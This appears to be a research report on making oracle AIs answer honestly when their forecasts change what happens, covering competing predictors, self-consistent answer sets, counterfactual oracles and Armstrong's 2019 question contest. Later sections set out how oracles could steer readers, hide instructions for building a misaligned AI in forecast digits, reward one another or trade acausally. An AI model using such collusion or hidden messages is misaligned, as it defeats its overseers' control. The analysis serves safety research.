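Hudson's solution uses at least two predictors and gives each one its own score minus the average score of the others. Suppose predictors A and B forecast p_A and p_B for the action the hospital takes, and the true probability of death is t. The difference between their expected squared errors is

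[t(1 − t) + (p_A − t)²] − [t(1 − t) + (p_B − t)²] = (p_A − t)² − (p_B − t)².

The uncertainty term t(1 − t), which a single oracle could reduce by steering its readers, cancels out. An action with a more predictable outcome helps both predictors equally, so neither gains an advantage by steering readers toward it.

The hospital also has to judge each action by only the most favourable forecast it has received for that action, then take the action that looks best. In the 2024 preprint of the paper, Hudson calls this rule "optimistic". The table shows what happens if both predictors correctly put the risk without extra care at 90%.

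| A's forecast with care | B's forecast with care | Hospital's choice | A's expected score | B's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | Extra care | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 20% | Extra care | −0.56 | +0.56 |
| 95% | 95% | No extra care | 0 | 0 |

In an equilibrium, no predictor can improve its score by changing only its own forecast. The last row cannot be an equilibrium, because if B switched to the honest 20%, the hospital would give the care, and B's score would rise by 0.56 while A's fell.

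The rule also works against understating the risk. If both predictors claimed that patients without extra care had only a 10% risk, the hospital would withhold the care. A could switch to the honest 90% without changing the hospital's decision, because the hospital would still rely on B's lower figure. A's expected gain from switching would be 0.64.

#### What the theorem guarantees

Hudson proves that with two or more predictors, honest forecasting is an equilibrium, and that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action she would choose if she knew the true probabilities. Hudson also proves that among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones of this kind can create the incentive, so ordinary competition for accuracy, in which each predictor keeps its own score, would not create it.

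The main theorem assumes that all predictors know the true probabilities and each maximises its own expected score. The decision-maker must have consistent preferences over outcomes and follow the optimistic rule even when the forecasts conflict. She may find that difficult, since it means discarding half the information she asked for. With exactly two predictors, she can instead average their forecasts if her preferences satisfy a standard axiom of expected-utility theory.

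Her list of actions must also be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a diner asks which restaurant to visit but doesn't say what he will order. A predictor could forecast that he won't enjoy his lunch, which might lead him to order something cheap and make the forecast come true. Listing every possible meal would make the list enormous, but he can ask about one half of the options against the other, keep one half, and repeat. Ten comparisons reduce 1,024 options to one.

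Forecasts for actions that nobody takes receive no score, so under the theorem predictors have no positive incentive to make them accurate. A decision-maker who wants to learn from these forecasts can choose at random among the actions she finds acceptable, without ever having to risk a disastrous one.

#### Experiments in a toy environment

Hudson tested the method on an artificial decision problem with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network supplied the true probabilities. A simulated user with random preferences read the forecasts and tended to choose actions with high expected value. Hudson deliberately trained the predictors to exploit their effect on the user's choice by letting the gradient pass through that choice.

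Predictors trained in this way without competition became the most accurate on the actions the user chose, because they steered the user towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. With the zero-sum score, both kinds of accuracy increased and the user's results continued to improve.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with predictors that had already learned to manipulate the user. One group then competed against exact copies of themselves. A second group competed against slightly different versions, which Hudson made by randomly switching off parts of the network. A third group trained without any gradient through the user's choice. The second group unlearned manipulation faster and more completely than the third, and the difference was statistically significant. Its advantage over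 the first group was not.

The exact copies behaved almost like the third group because the two methods produce nearly identical gradients. In this setting, competition therefore has much the same effect as a stop-gradient, even when the training method would otherwise exploit the predictor's influence.

The results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule, averaged the forecasts or used more than two predictors, though the paper shows the size of the effects only in graphs. The experiments support the claim about incentives, but they cannot test how a capable system with other aims would behave, because these small networks had no goals beyond their training score.

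#### If the predictors collude

The scores in the joint rule always add up to zero, so the predictors as a group neither gain nor lose by lying together. In the table, each predictor scores 0 whether both are honest or both claim 95%, although the patients are treated differently in the two cases. The joint lie is unstable only because B can get a higher score by betraying A.

That temptation may be too weak if the predictors care about anything besides their scores. Two misaligned AIs that both wanted the hospital to withhold care could agree on the lie without either losing points to the other. Two copies of one model might not even need to communicate, because each could expect the other to reason as it does. Hudson's theorems apply only to predictors that change their forecasts one at a time or, in the 2024 preprint, to groups that cooperate to raise their scores. Cooperation of that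 kind helps the decision-maker. When she averages three or more forecasts, one honest predictor may be unable to move the average far enough to expose a liar and take its points, but several together can.

A third, honest predictor would only partly protect the hospital from two that collude. If the two claim that extra care is useless, the third can correct them, because the hospital uses the most favourable forecast. But if they claim that patients do well without care, the hospital believes them whatever the third reports, and the patients go without care even though the colluders lose points.

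The theorem assumes that the predictors share the same knowledge, which makes it harder to prevent them from coordinating. The easiest way to give two predictors the same information is to run them as one model, as in the experiments, but this also makes coordination easiest. Predictors from different developers would be less likely to share a hidden goal, but also less likely to know the same things.

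### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig keeps a single oracle and removes its choice by changing the form of its answer. The oracle reports a set C of probabilities, and a rule fixed in advance determines which set. The reaction function now takes sets as inputs, so f(C) is the probability that results when people read C, and f(∅) is still the baseline.

The simplest requirement would be that the set contains the resulting probability. This is too weak, because the set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 always satisfies it and gives people no information. For the start-up founder, the one-member sets {0.1} and {0.9} also satisfy it, so the oracle would again have to choose between them.

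Heitzig therefore also considers what readers may do with the answer. Someone who hears "0.1 or 0.9" may decide to believe only 0.9 and act on that. A set is strongly self-consistent if it contains exactly the probabilities that can result when readers adopt some part of it:

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

Such an answer is correct under every permitted reading, and every number in it results from some reading. Ignoring the answer also counts as a reading, so the answer always includes the baseline.

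Let F(C) be the set of all reactions to parts of C. Adding numbers to C can add reactions but never remove any. The Knaster–Tarski theorem therefore implies that F has a least fixed point, which here means a strongly self-consistent set that lies inside every other one. Heitzig proposes that the oracle report this least set. If readers' reactions have no effect on the event, the set contains a single number, the ordinary forecast.

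The theorem does not require continuity, so the method works even in the intensive care example, where no single public forecast can be correct. If the staff respond to the pair of 20% and 90% by either giving or withholding extra care, the least set is {0.2, 0.9}. The answer is true, but unlike Hudson's conditional forecasts, it doesn't show the staff that their own decision makes the difference.

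#### The founder's answer

Heitzig works through the founder's question with a baseline of 0.4. If the founder hears a single number p, her chance of success becomes g(p), a rising curve that meets the diagonal at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. If she hears a set, she responds to the midpoint m of its range, and the width w of the range unsettles her and pulls the outcome back towards the baseline:

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) · g(m) + 0.6w · 0.4.

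A computer can build the least set starting from the empty set. The reaction to the empty set is 0.4, so 0.4 goes in. If people adopt 0.4, the founder's chance becomes 0.31, so 0.31 goes in too. Adopting 0.31 alone gives 0.23, and adopting 0.31 and 0.4 together gives 0.27. The set now contains 0.4, 0.31, 0.27 and 0.23, and the process continues downwards.

The process ends with every value from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40. Of the three self-fulfilling answers, this set contains only 0.1. The process never reaches the other two, 0.8 and 0.9, because the baseline lies below 0.8, the unstable answer that separates forecasts that drift down from those that drift up.

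Heitzig also offers an even-handed variant, the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-fulfilling answer. For the founder, this is the whole interval from 0.10 to 0.90. In both cases a fixed rule determines the answer, but people must choose the rule beforehand.

Under Heitzig's assumptions about the founder, the announcements have these effects:

| What people read | Founder's chance of success |
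|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 |
| The least set | about 0.22 |
| The interval from 0.10 to 0.90 | about 0.41 |

The least set prevents the oracle from favouring an outcome, but it almost halves the founder's chance, and nothing in the rule directs the outcome towards her interests. The scaffold in Bengio's design could help her by announcing 0.9, but only because its designers had specified that failure is a harm. Heitzig suggests that the scaffold could use his rule to choose between self-fulfilling answers without relying on anyone's judgement.

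#### Wide answers and the pull of the baseline

Scattered points are awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers oracles that may report only intervals. Under three conditions, the interval runs from the baseline to the self-fulfilling answer that people would reach by starting at the baseline and repeatedly updating. Higher forecasts must never lower the outcome, the reaction must be continuous, and the reaction to a range must stay within the span of reactions to its individual values. The oracle would tell the company in the first section that its profit will be between 6 and 10.5. The founder's reaction to ranges breaks the last condition, but a direct calculation still gives an interval of the same kind, from 0.10 to 0.40.

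When readers react against a forecast, the interval can be very wide. For the traffic jam in the first section, the interval must contain both the baseline of 0.9 and 0.18, the value after drivers react to that baseline. If ranges provoke no new reactions, the oracle reports "between 0.18 and 0.9", which would hardly help anyone decide whether to drive.

The answer can also depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose the founder's investors react to single numbers as before and Heitzig's conditions for intervals hold. A baseline of 0.79 then gives an interval from 0.10 to 0.79, while a baseline of 0.81 gives one from 0.81 to 0.90. A two-point error in estimating what would happen without an answer could therefore turn a discouraging report into an encouraging one. The oracle cannot choose between answers here, but any system that could shift the baseline estimate would regain some of that choice.

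### Who has to know the reaction function

These proposals differ in how much someone must know about the readers, and in who that is.

| Method | Who needs to know how readers react | Where the knowledge comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Special scoring rule for two outcomes | The oracle knows f; the designer needs only a limit on its slope | The oracle's own model of its readers |
| Training with a stop-gradient | Nobody | Outcomes that follow published forecasts |
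| Competing predictors | Nobody needs f, but the decision-maker must list her possible actions and fix her decision rule | Outcomes of the actions she takes |
| Least self-consistent set | The oracle estimates f for every permitted set | Outcomes after the sets it announces, extended to all the others |

Stop-gradient training requires the least knowledge in advance, but it learns by publishing imperfect forecasts and observing their effects. This is tolerable for road traffic, where thousands of similar mornings provide data. It is a poor way to learn how depositors react to a forecast that their bank will fail, because each trial could cause a bank to fail.

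Competition removes the need for a model of the readers, but it requires them to commit to a rule for choosing their actions. This suits a hospital or a firm that makes one decision at a time. But a stock-market forecast has millions of readers who choose for themselves, and no decision-maker can list their actions or bind them to a rule.

Heitzig's design requires the most knowledge. A network estimates the outcome for each set the oracle might report, and a separate search program finds the least set. Developers train the network only for accuracy, with no signal from the program's selection. But each event shows them only how people react to the one answer they read. With probabilities in steps of 0.01, there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ possible sets, or 5,151 if the oracle can report only non-empty intervals. Heitzig leaves open how to estimate reactions to answers the oracle has never given.

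If the conditions for intervals hold, the program needs only the baseline and the reactions to single numbers. But like Holtman's oracle, it never observes the baseline directly, because people always get an answer.

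## Whether an answer about a world without readers is useful

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Anyone who uses the answer has read it, so she lives in a different world from the one it describes.

Heitzig thinks an answer about a world without readers is unsuitable whenever the outcome depends on what people believe. The premise "assuming I never learn this answer" becomes false as soon as the user reads the reply. He adds that the premise was never true of her, because she already knew when she asked that she would read the answer.

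He directed this objection at the suggestion that people ask how likely an event is if the answer is deleted or has no effect. He attributes that suggestion to a 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues and a 2026 paper by Fornasiere and colleagues. In Armstrong's design, the answer is sometimes really deleted, and it then correctly describes the situation of the manager who asked for it, but she can't read it. Any answer she can read describes the case in which it was deleted. Armstrong conceded the point in *Contest*, where he wrote that the answer is "about another world, that we don't inhabit."

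His defence is that the answer has a clear meaning and its definition contains no loop. This helps whoever has to define the question, but a user who wants to know what will happen still has to deal with the loop herself. For example, a manager who reads a profit forecast has to work out how investors will react to it, and the investors may be making the same calculation.

This matters less for warnings because, as Holtman noted, people want them to turn into "self-negating prophecies". A user who hears that a dam will probably fail needs to know what would happen if she carried on as before, which is what the baseline describes. The forecast doesn't need to stay correct after she repairs the dam.

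Heitzig is therefore right that the answer can be wrong about the user's world, but this matters only for some questions. Whether it matters depends on how much reading the answer changes the outcome and on what the user does with the number.

### When the gap matters

A counterfactual oracle answers with the baseline, b. Once people have read this answer, the expected outcome is f(b). The table compares b and f(b) for several of the report's earlier examples and for an earthquake with an invented probability of 0.02.

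| Question | Oracle's answer, b | Outcome after people read it, f(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Will an earthquake strike this month? | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Will this patient die, if the staff give no extra care without a forecast? | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Will this patient die, if the staff give extra care without a forecast? | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| What profit will the company make? | 6 | 7.8 |
| Will the founder's start-up succeed? | 0.40 | 0.31 |

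**The answer barely affects the outcome.** A forecast can't cause or prevent an earthquake, so it is as accurate after people read it as before. The same is true of an answer about whether a conjecture has a proof. But the wording of the question matters, because the number of people an earthquake kills depends on whether anyone has told them to leave.

**The gap is harmless or wanted.** In Hudson's intensive care example, extra care cuts a patient's risk of death from 90% to 20%, and the staff give it if the forecast is above 70%. If the staff normally give no extra care, a counterfactual oracle predicts 90%. The staff then give the care, which makes the forecast wrong by 70 percentage points and saves most of the patients.

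The answer can also mislead. Suppose the staff in the same unit give extra care to every patient who has no forecast, so the baseline risk is now 20%. The staff read this figure, conclude that the patient is in little danger and withhold the extra care, which raises the risk to 90%. The forecast was correct for a world in which the patient received that care, but the staff took it as a reason to withhold the care. The founder's case is milder. She and her investors hear that she has a 40% chance of success, and her chance falls to 31%.

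The two hospital cases differ only in what the staff do when they have no forecast. To act safely on a counterfactual answer, users therefore need to know what people would do without it. They also need to consider who will read it. A forecast of next month's share price may be nearly harmless if one small investor sees it, but badly wrong if the whole market does.

Users can bring the answer closer to their own world by publishing it and asking again. The next forecast assumes that people know the previous answer but not the new one. If investors react only to the latest forecast they have read, the oracle's profit forecasts will climb from 6 towards the self-fulfilling answer of 10.5. An entry in Armstrong's contest uses this method to prepare a candidate for a debate. The oracle predicts the debate, the candidate practises against the prediction, and the oracle predicts the debate again.

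At each step the oracle still has no reason to favour any outcome, but repetition can do harm. The founder would hear 0.40, then 0.31, then 0.23, and each publication would reduce her chances further, so she would do better to stop asking.

### What a machine has to be able to check

Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that the quality of the answers people read depends on how well the automatic system scores the ones they don't read. The user must therefore specify the outcome, the source of the data and the date the episode ends.

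A precise question may not be the one people care about. A contest participant who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project forecasting tournament recalled a question about whether two countries would sign a peace treaty. Forecasters thought a lasting peace was unlikely, so they gave a signing a low probability. The countries signed a treaty that collapsed two days later, and the low forecasts scored badly even though the forecasters had been right about the peace.

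Some questions also commit people to act after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if doctors try the treatment whenever an erasure occurs, since otherwise there is no result to score it against. A hospital that asked about 40 treatments, with erasures 1 time in 20, would on average have to try two of them without seeing the oracle's answers.

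This limits how far the hospital can protect itself from misleading answers. The staff could ask for two forecasts of each patient's risk, one with extra care and one without. But to score the forecast without extra care, they would sometimes have to withhold that care from a patient who probably needed it. The method is much easier to justify for comparing two treatments when doctors don't know which is better, as in an ordinary clinical trial.

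Choosing one option from a long list raises a different problem. In *Contest*, Armstrong supposes that someone wants to fund the best of a million AI safety projects. If an erasure occurs, the funder picks teams A and B at random, supports both for a year and compares their results. The oracle must identify which team A would most consistently outperform any team B.

Armstrong does not spell out the scoring there. If the oracle receives a score only when the funder draws the team it named as team A, it will receive one in a million erasures. An oracle that already understood the arrangement would still do best by naming the strongest team, because every team has the same chance of being drawn. But an oracle that had to learn from its scores would almost never get one.

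Open-ended questions need a human answer for comparison. One reader of *Contest* asked how an oracle could explain the importance of coffee to the American economy. Another suggested having an expert write the best possible essay after each erasure, then using a program to measure how closely the oracle's essay resembled the expert's. The second reader added that this would produce only human-level work.

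### Asking another oracle after an erasure

Users will be tempted to replace an erased answer, especially if the question is important. Suppose the manager's company has two counterfactual oracles, A and B, and she asks B whenever an erasure hides A's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke write E₁ for the erasure of A's answer and E₂ for the erasure of B's. The manager wants to know 𝔼(F | E₁, E₂), the expected profit if she reads neither answer. But A's best answer is 𝔼(F | E₁), the expected profit if she cannot read A's answer but may well have read B's.

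For the company in the first section, B predicts the true baseline of 6, because nobody asks a third oracle. Suppose again that erasures occur 1 time in 20. If A's answer is erased, there is a 95% chance that people will read B's forecast, which raises the profit to 7.8, and a 5% chance that they will read nothing. A therefore predicts

0.95 × 7.8 + 0.05 × 6 = 7.71.

The manager would take 7.71 for the profit without a forecast, although most of the difference from 6 comes from B's influence on investors.

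A longer line of replacement oracles makes the error larger. If aₙ is the best answer for an oracle at the head of a line of n, then a₁ = 6 and

aₙ₊₁ = 0.95(4.2 + 0.6aₙ) + 0.05aₙ = 3.99 + 0.62aₙ.

| Oracles in the line | Answer from the oracle at its head |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 7.71 |
| 3 | 8.77 |
| 4 | 9.43 |
| 10 | 10.44 |

The answers approach 10.5, the self-fulfilling answer that the design was supposed to avoid. With only a few oracles, the last one still ties the answers to the baseline, and none of them gains by manipulating anyone. The main problem is that users no longer know which world the answer describes. An endless line has no last oracle to tie the answers to the baseline, so a question with several self-fulfilling answers again has no single correct reply.

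An endless line of oracles could arise even with only one real oracle, if its makers told it to assume that it did not exist. Being asked an important question is strong evidence that people want an oracle's answer. If this oracle had never existed, they would probably have built another. The replacement would also assume that it did not exist, so it would predict a replacement of its own, and so on. If people always read the replacement's answer, the only consistent prediction for the company is 10.5.

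A similar problem might arise without any such instruction. Rubi and Johannes suggest in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that an oracle might learn to predict a world in which people consult some oracle, without recognising that oracle as itself.

The simplest fix is for users to promise not to ask again. In Armstrong's sample entry for the contest, users ask for Google's share price a month ahead. If an erasure occurs, they may not ask this oracle or any other the same question until the month is over. The promise has to be credible, because the oracle predicts what people will do after an erasure. A contest participant, discussing a related problem, suggested "erasure insurance", which would compensate clients who had to go without an answer. This would make the promise easier to keep.

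Another repair is to score each oracle only when the answers of both are erased. Each oracle's best answer is then 𝔼(F | E₁, E₂), as the manager wanted. With independent erasures at 1 in 20, both would occur together only once in 400 questions, so the oracles would receive far less training. A single random draw for both would keep the rate at 1 in 20, but it would leave the manager without a second answer when one is erased. Such coordination is easy inside one company but harder between rivals who have each built an oracle to predict the same market.

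An oracle could also assume that nobody can ever read any oracle's answer, rather than that it does not exist. People in such a world would have no reason to build a replacement, since its answers would be unreadable too. Holtman warns that an oracle's answers become harder to interpret and use if people in its planning world routinely consult a second oracle when the first shows a blank screen. His design could include the broader assumption by blanking every oracle's screen in that world. But the more the imagined world differs from the real one, the less evidence the oracle has about how people would behave in it.

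### A contest for safe and useful questions

In 2019 Armstrong asked readers of *Contest* to find questions that would get useful work out of these designs without increasing risk. He offered $350 each for the best question for a counterfactual oracle and the best question for a low-bandwidth oracle, and $300 for interesting ideas that didn't quite work. Entrants had until 31 August to post their suggestions as comments.

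After seeing some early entries, Armstrong also required each one to state how long the episode would last and how to calculate the outcome. Entrants generally could not use several oracles on the same problem unless they explained why this would work. These rules excluded many of the questions people most wanted to ask, such as what forms of faster-than-light travel are possible, because no one could score the answer by the end of an episode.

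Wei Dai suggested asking a counterfactual oracle to predict the best posts on the Alignment Forum during some future period. After an erasure, a program would compare the predicted posts with those that readers had actually ranked highest. Other participants proposed similar questions:

- What would a person think about a problem after ten years of work on it?
- What useful message would the user write to her past self a week from now?
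- How would a citizens' assembly vote on a law after months of hearings?

For most of these questions, the difference between the two worlds does little harm. Researchers who read a predicted post will write something else, so the prediction will be wrong about what appears on the forum, but a good argument in the post is just as good if nobody publishes it.

The oracle could also save a lot of time. Suppose a group has 20 questions that would each take a year to study, and erasures occur 1 time in 20. On average, the group does one year of real work and receives predictions of the other 19 reports. The quality of these predictions depends on how well the oracle can predict research that nobody has done yet, and on the program that compares texts. Dai noted that if this program were insecure, the oracle might produce text that attacked it, in which case users might need a simpler measure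 of similarity.

In another entry, a participant called evhub proposed deliberately asking the oracle further questions after an erasure. A human would answer the original question with the oracle's help on subquestions, and a program would compare the human's answer with the oracle's hidden one. The aim was for the oracle to predict the work of a human with an oracle's help, which could be better than the work of a human alone. Dai asked whether the oracle might then answer subquestions in a way that made the human's final answer easier to predict.

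One response was to reward the oracle only if erasures also hid all its answers to the subquestions. But then people would have to do all the work themselves. With ten subquestions per question and four levels of subquestions, they would have to answer 11,111 questions, including the original. Dai preferred to have the oracle simply predict what some humans would write after thinking normally for a while.

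#### The results

Armstrong announced the winners in June 2020 in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* He thought the best entries for the counterfactual oracle used it to speed up difficult human work by predicting what people would have achieved, and he gave the prize for that oracle to Dai.

Dai and William_S shared the low-bandwidth prize. Dai proposed asking the oracle where investigators should look for evidence of the most serious crime being planned or committed. William_S proposed asking it to choose the most useful line of criticism of a plan for building a safe AI. People would spend equal time on that criticism and one chosen at random, then reward the oracle if its choice had been more useful.

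In the comments on Armstrong's reminder, *Under a week left to win $1,000! By questioning Oracle AIs* (2019), Dai suggested that future contests reserve some prize money for people who found flaws in entries. That contest gave critics $200 of the $300 for other ideas. Christiano received $50 for criticizing evhub's proposal, which also won $50. The largest of these awards, $150, went to a participant who noticed that oracles with overlapping prediction periods might carry messages from future AI systems. Two awards of $25 made up the rest.

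The contest showed that people could find questions whose answers would be useful even though those answers described a world where nobody read them. Armstrong judged only the written proposals, so the contest didn't test whether an oracle could answer the questions.

#### Why attacks are hard to ask about

Warnings about attacks seem ideal for a counterfactual oracle, because users want to prevent the event it predicts. A contest entry called "Pre-crime" proposed asking the oracle to predict future crimes and scoring its answers against a database of crimes that occurred. The entry acknowledged that the oracle could not usefully predict a crime that disabled it or its scoring system, because no score would follow. Another entry noted that the same is true of natural disasters, so a reassuring forecast might give people a false sense of security.

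Suppose there is a 10% chance of an attack that destroys the scoring system, a 20% chance of an attack that leaves it working, and a 70% chance of no attack. The total chance of an attack is 30%. If the oracle scores 0 whenever an attack destroys the system, those cases cannot affect its choice of answer. Its best forecast is the probability of an attack among the remaining cases, 0.2/0.9, or about 22%. If every attack would destroy the system, the best forecast is 0, however likely an attack is.

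One participant suggested rewarding the oracle immediately as if an attack would occur, then correcting the reward later if the system survived and there had been no attack. If an attack destroyed the system, the first reward would stand, so the most serious attacks would count. This could work if the oracle's makers had programmed it to care directly about its recorded reward. Dai objected that an oracle built by machine learning would still learn only from cases where its training system survived, and so would learn not to predict successful attacks.

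He found one partial remedy, which is for users to treat the probability an oracle gives to a failed attack as a warning. Few attacks are certain to succeed, so an oracle that expects an attempt will still give some probability to failure. In the example, the 22% covers only attacks that the scoring system would survive to record, so the true risk may be much higher.

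## Whether other AI systems can reward an oracle in the erased episodes

The safety proof for the counterfactual oracle assumes that an answer nobody reads can earn a reward only by being accurate. But other AI systems keep running after an erasure. If one of them gained control of the oracle's computer, or of the event the oracle was predicting, it could look up the hidden answer and reward the oracle for it. The oracle would then have a reason to give answers that would help this other system when people read them.

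Armstrong and the participants in his 2019 contest described several ways other AI systems could reward an oracle in the erased episodes. Some require AI systems to strike bargains without communicating, while others require only two companies with oracles that forecast the same market.

### A message from a future AI

The contest participant cousin_it proposed asking an oracle to predict the message a user would write to her past self a week later, but then noticed a flaw. If an erasure hides the answer and a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend) takes over during that week, the AI could write the message itself. An oracle that predicted this correctly would pass the AI's message to everyone who read its answers.

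Armstrong analysed a version in which the oracle benefits from helping the AI. The oracle forecasts a share price two days ahead, and a misaligned AI will take control in one day if nobody reads the forecast. The deal then works as follows:

1. The oracle gives its answer, and an erasure hides it.
2. A day later, the AI takes control and finds the stored answer.
3. If the answer contains instructions that would have led readers to build a misaligned AI immediately, the AI moves the share price to match the forecast or gives the oracle the maximum reward. Otherwise it does nothing for the oracle.
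4. The oracle expects this, so it puts the instructions in all its answers. It might hide them in the last digits of the forecast, where they barely affect its accuracy.
5. In most episodes no erasure occurs. People read the answer, follow the instructions and build a misaligned AI a day early.

The oracle gets nothing from the last step, because its reward is 0 whenever people read its answer. It needs to reason only about causes and effects in the erased episodes. But it must expect that the AI will exist before the forecast falls due, will control the reward, and will keep its side of the bargain.

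Wei Dai pointed out that the bargain requires more of the AI. By the time the AI can reward the oracle, the erasure has already happened and nobody has read the instructions. Rewarding the oracle cannot make the AI arise any earlier in its own world, so the AI would have to accept a loss for the sake of a world in which the erasure did not occur.

This resembles a problem from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a completely reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected gain of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, but once the coin has landed tails, paying only costs you $100.

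According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, an agent using causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it causes, should refuse to pay. An agent using updateless decision theory should pay, because it chooses the policy that was best before the coin toss.

For the future AI, the erasure takes the place of the coin toss. Suppose the AI loses c units of value by rewarding the oracle and gains b by arising a day earlier, and erasures occur 1 time in 100. A policy of rewarding the oracle is worthwhile if 0.99b > 0.01c, so b needs to be only slightly more than 1% of c. An updateless AI could therefore find the deal very attractive, while an AI that considers only the future consequences of its actions would refuse it.

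Even an updateless AI would have to consider other bargains it might face. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second being that gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega. If you had more than about a one-in-three chance of meeting this being instead of Omega, you would do better with a policy of refusing.

#### How the message travels back

The deal can extend to oracles that finish their work long before the AI would have arisen. Suppose a misaligned AI will arise on day 10 without any help, and each day a different oracle answers a question by forecasting two days ahead.

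| Oracle answers on | Forecast falls due on | AI arises if an erasure hides this answer | AI arises if people read this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 9 | Day 11 | Day 10, without help | Day 9 |
| Day 8 | Day 10 | Day 9, because people read the next oracle's answer | Day 8 |
| Day 7 | Day 9 | Day 8, for the same reason | Day 7 |

Each oracle expects an AI to arise in time to reward it, so the instructions pass backwards through every oracle whose prediction period overlaps with the next oracle's. The periods can differ in length, but an AI must arise before each one ends, because an oracle gains nothing from an AI that arises after its final score.

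Armstrong observed that this chain can only hasten the arrival of a misaligned AI, because without one at the end, nobody rewards the last oracle. This limit is weaker when the future is uncertain. Suppose an AI would raise the oracle's score by 0.2, and hiding the instructions in its answer lowers its score by 0.001 if no AI arises. The oracle then gains on average by including them even if a misaligned AI has only a 1% chance of arising in time. Readers who followed the instructions would turn that 1% chance into near certainty. Armstrong noted a related danger if both friendly and misaligned AIs are possible but only the misaligned ones would reward the oracle.

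cousin_it concluded that people shouldn't use oracles that give long answers. Dai thought this was too categorical, because such an oracle might still be the best option available in some circumstances.

### Two oracles that reward each other

Two oracles could also bring about a misaligned AI that would not otherwise have arisen. Each earns its reward when an erasure hides its own answer, but people will usually be reading the other oracle's answer at that time. Armstrong describes this trade:

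1. Oracle A's answer includes a design for an AI that would give oracle B the maximum reward. B's answer includes one for an AI that would reward A.
2. If an erasure hides only B's answer, people read A's and build the AI, which rewards B.
3. If an erasure hides only A's answer, people read B's and build the AI, which rewards A.
4. If erasures hide both answers, nobody builds anything, and each oracle scores slightly worse than it would have with an honest answer.
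5. If people read both answers, they build an AI, but neither oracle receives a reward.

Let e be the probability of an erasure for each oracle, with the two erasures independent. Let g be the amount an oracle gains over an honest score when the AI rewards it, and h the amount it loses when erasures hide both answers. If an erasure hides A's answer, people read B's with probability 1 − e. The trade therefore benefits A if

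(1 − e)g > e·h.

At e = 0.01, g needs to be only about 1% of h. If erasures occurred 1 time in 20, g would have to exceed about 5% of h, and if they occurred half the time, it would have to exceed h itself. Making erasures rarer gives users more answers but also makes the trade more attractive.

At e = 0.01, exactly one oracle has its answer erased in about 2% of episodes, and the AI can reward that oracle only in those episodes. Yet people would read at least one dangerous answer in 99.99% of episodes.

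#### Twins and coordination

Would the oracles make this trade without communicating? In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) consider twins who reason identically and choose in separate rooms whether to cooperate or defect. Each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she receives $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

A causal decision theorist defects, because this earns her an extra $1,000 whatever her twin does. A functional decision theorist considers which output of her decision procedure would give the best result. Her twin uses the same procedure, so their choices will match, and she cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which get the same answer to a sum although neither affects the other.

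Cooperating can be the better choice even if the twins aren't identical. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers agents whose decisions are 80% correlated. If the twins' choices match 80% of the time, cooperating has an expected value of $800,000 and defecting $201,000. Cooperating is still better as long as their choices match slightly more than half the time.

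Acausal trade is an exchange between agents that cannot communicate or affect each other. Each agent does what the other wants because it predicts the other will do the same. The oracles' exchange differs because the AI that people build can probably see what both oracles did before it gives any reward. Armstrong said that, for this reason, his earlier method for preventing acausal trade would not work here.

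*Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that acausal reasoning could also cancel the benefit of making an oracle episodic. An oracle could accept a slightly worse score on its current question to help its past and future copies, if it expected them to do the same for it.

Giving every oracle causal decision theory isn't necessarily enough to prevent their trade. Twins who use that theory don't cooperate in the twins' dilemma, but the oracles' trade has a different structure. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8, a dangerous answer scores 1 if an AI rewards it and 0.5 otherwise, and the AI doesn't change the score of an honest answer. At e = 0.01, A's expected scores when an erasure hides its answer are as follows.

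| A's answer | B's answer is honest | B's answer is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Dangerous | 0.50 | 0.995 |

A and B each do best by matching what the other does. This is a coordination game, like choosing which side of the road to drive on. It has two equilibria, one where both oracles are honest and one where both are dangerous, and in either one, neither oracle gains by switching alone.

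Armstrong lists groups of causal counterfactual oracles as safe because they do not trade with one another. However, causal reasoning tells each oracle only how to respond to what it expects from the other. In the example, a causal oracle will give the dangerous answer if it thinks there is more than a 61% chance that its partner will too. The general threshold is

h / [(1 − e)(g + h)].

If the oracles can hide the AI's design so well that h falls to 0.001, the threshold falls to about 0.5%. Causal oracles are therefore safe only if they are confident that their partners are honest. They might well be confident, since nothing in the setup gives them a reason to doubt it.

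Armstrong shows how a functional oracle could supply that reason. Suppose B uses functional decision theory, A uses causal decision theory, and each knows the other's code. If B commits to the dangerous answer, A will see this and do the same. B may not need to commit in advance if A can predict that B will give the dangerous answer whatever A does. So if a rival's oracle isn't causal, a company can't protect itself just by making its own oracle causal.

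The AI could also use threats. Suppose it gives a dangerous answer a score of only 0.8 and an honest answer 0. If A expects B to give a dangerous answer, A expects to score 0.797 with a dangerous answer and 0.008 with an honest one. A would therefore give a dangerous answer too, even though both oracles would score slightly better if both were honest.

#### Trading in forecasts alone

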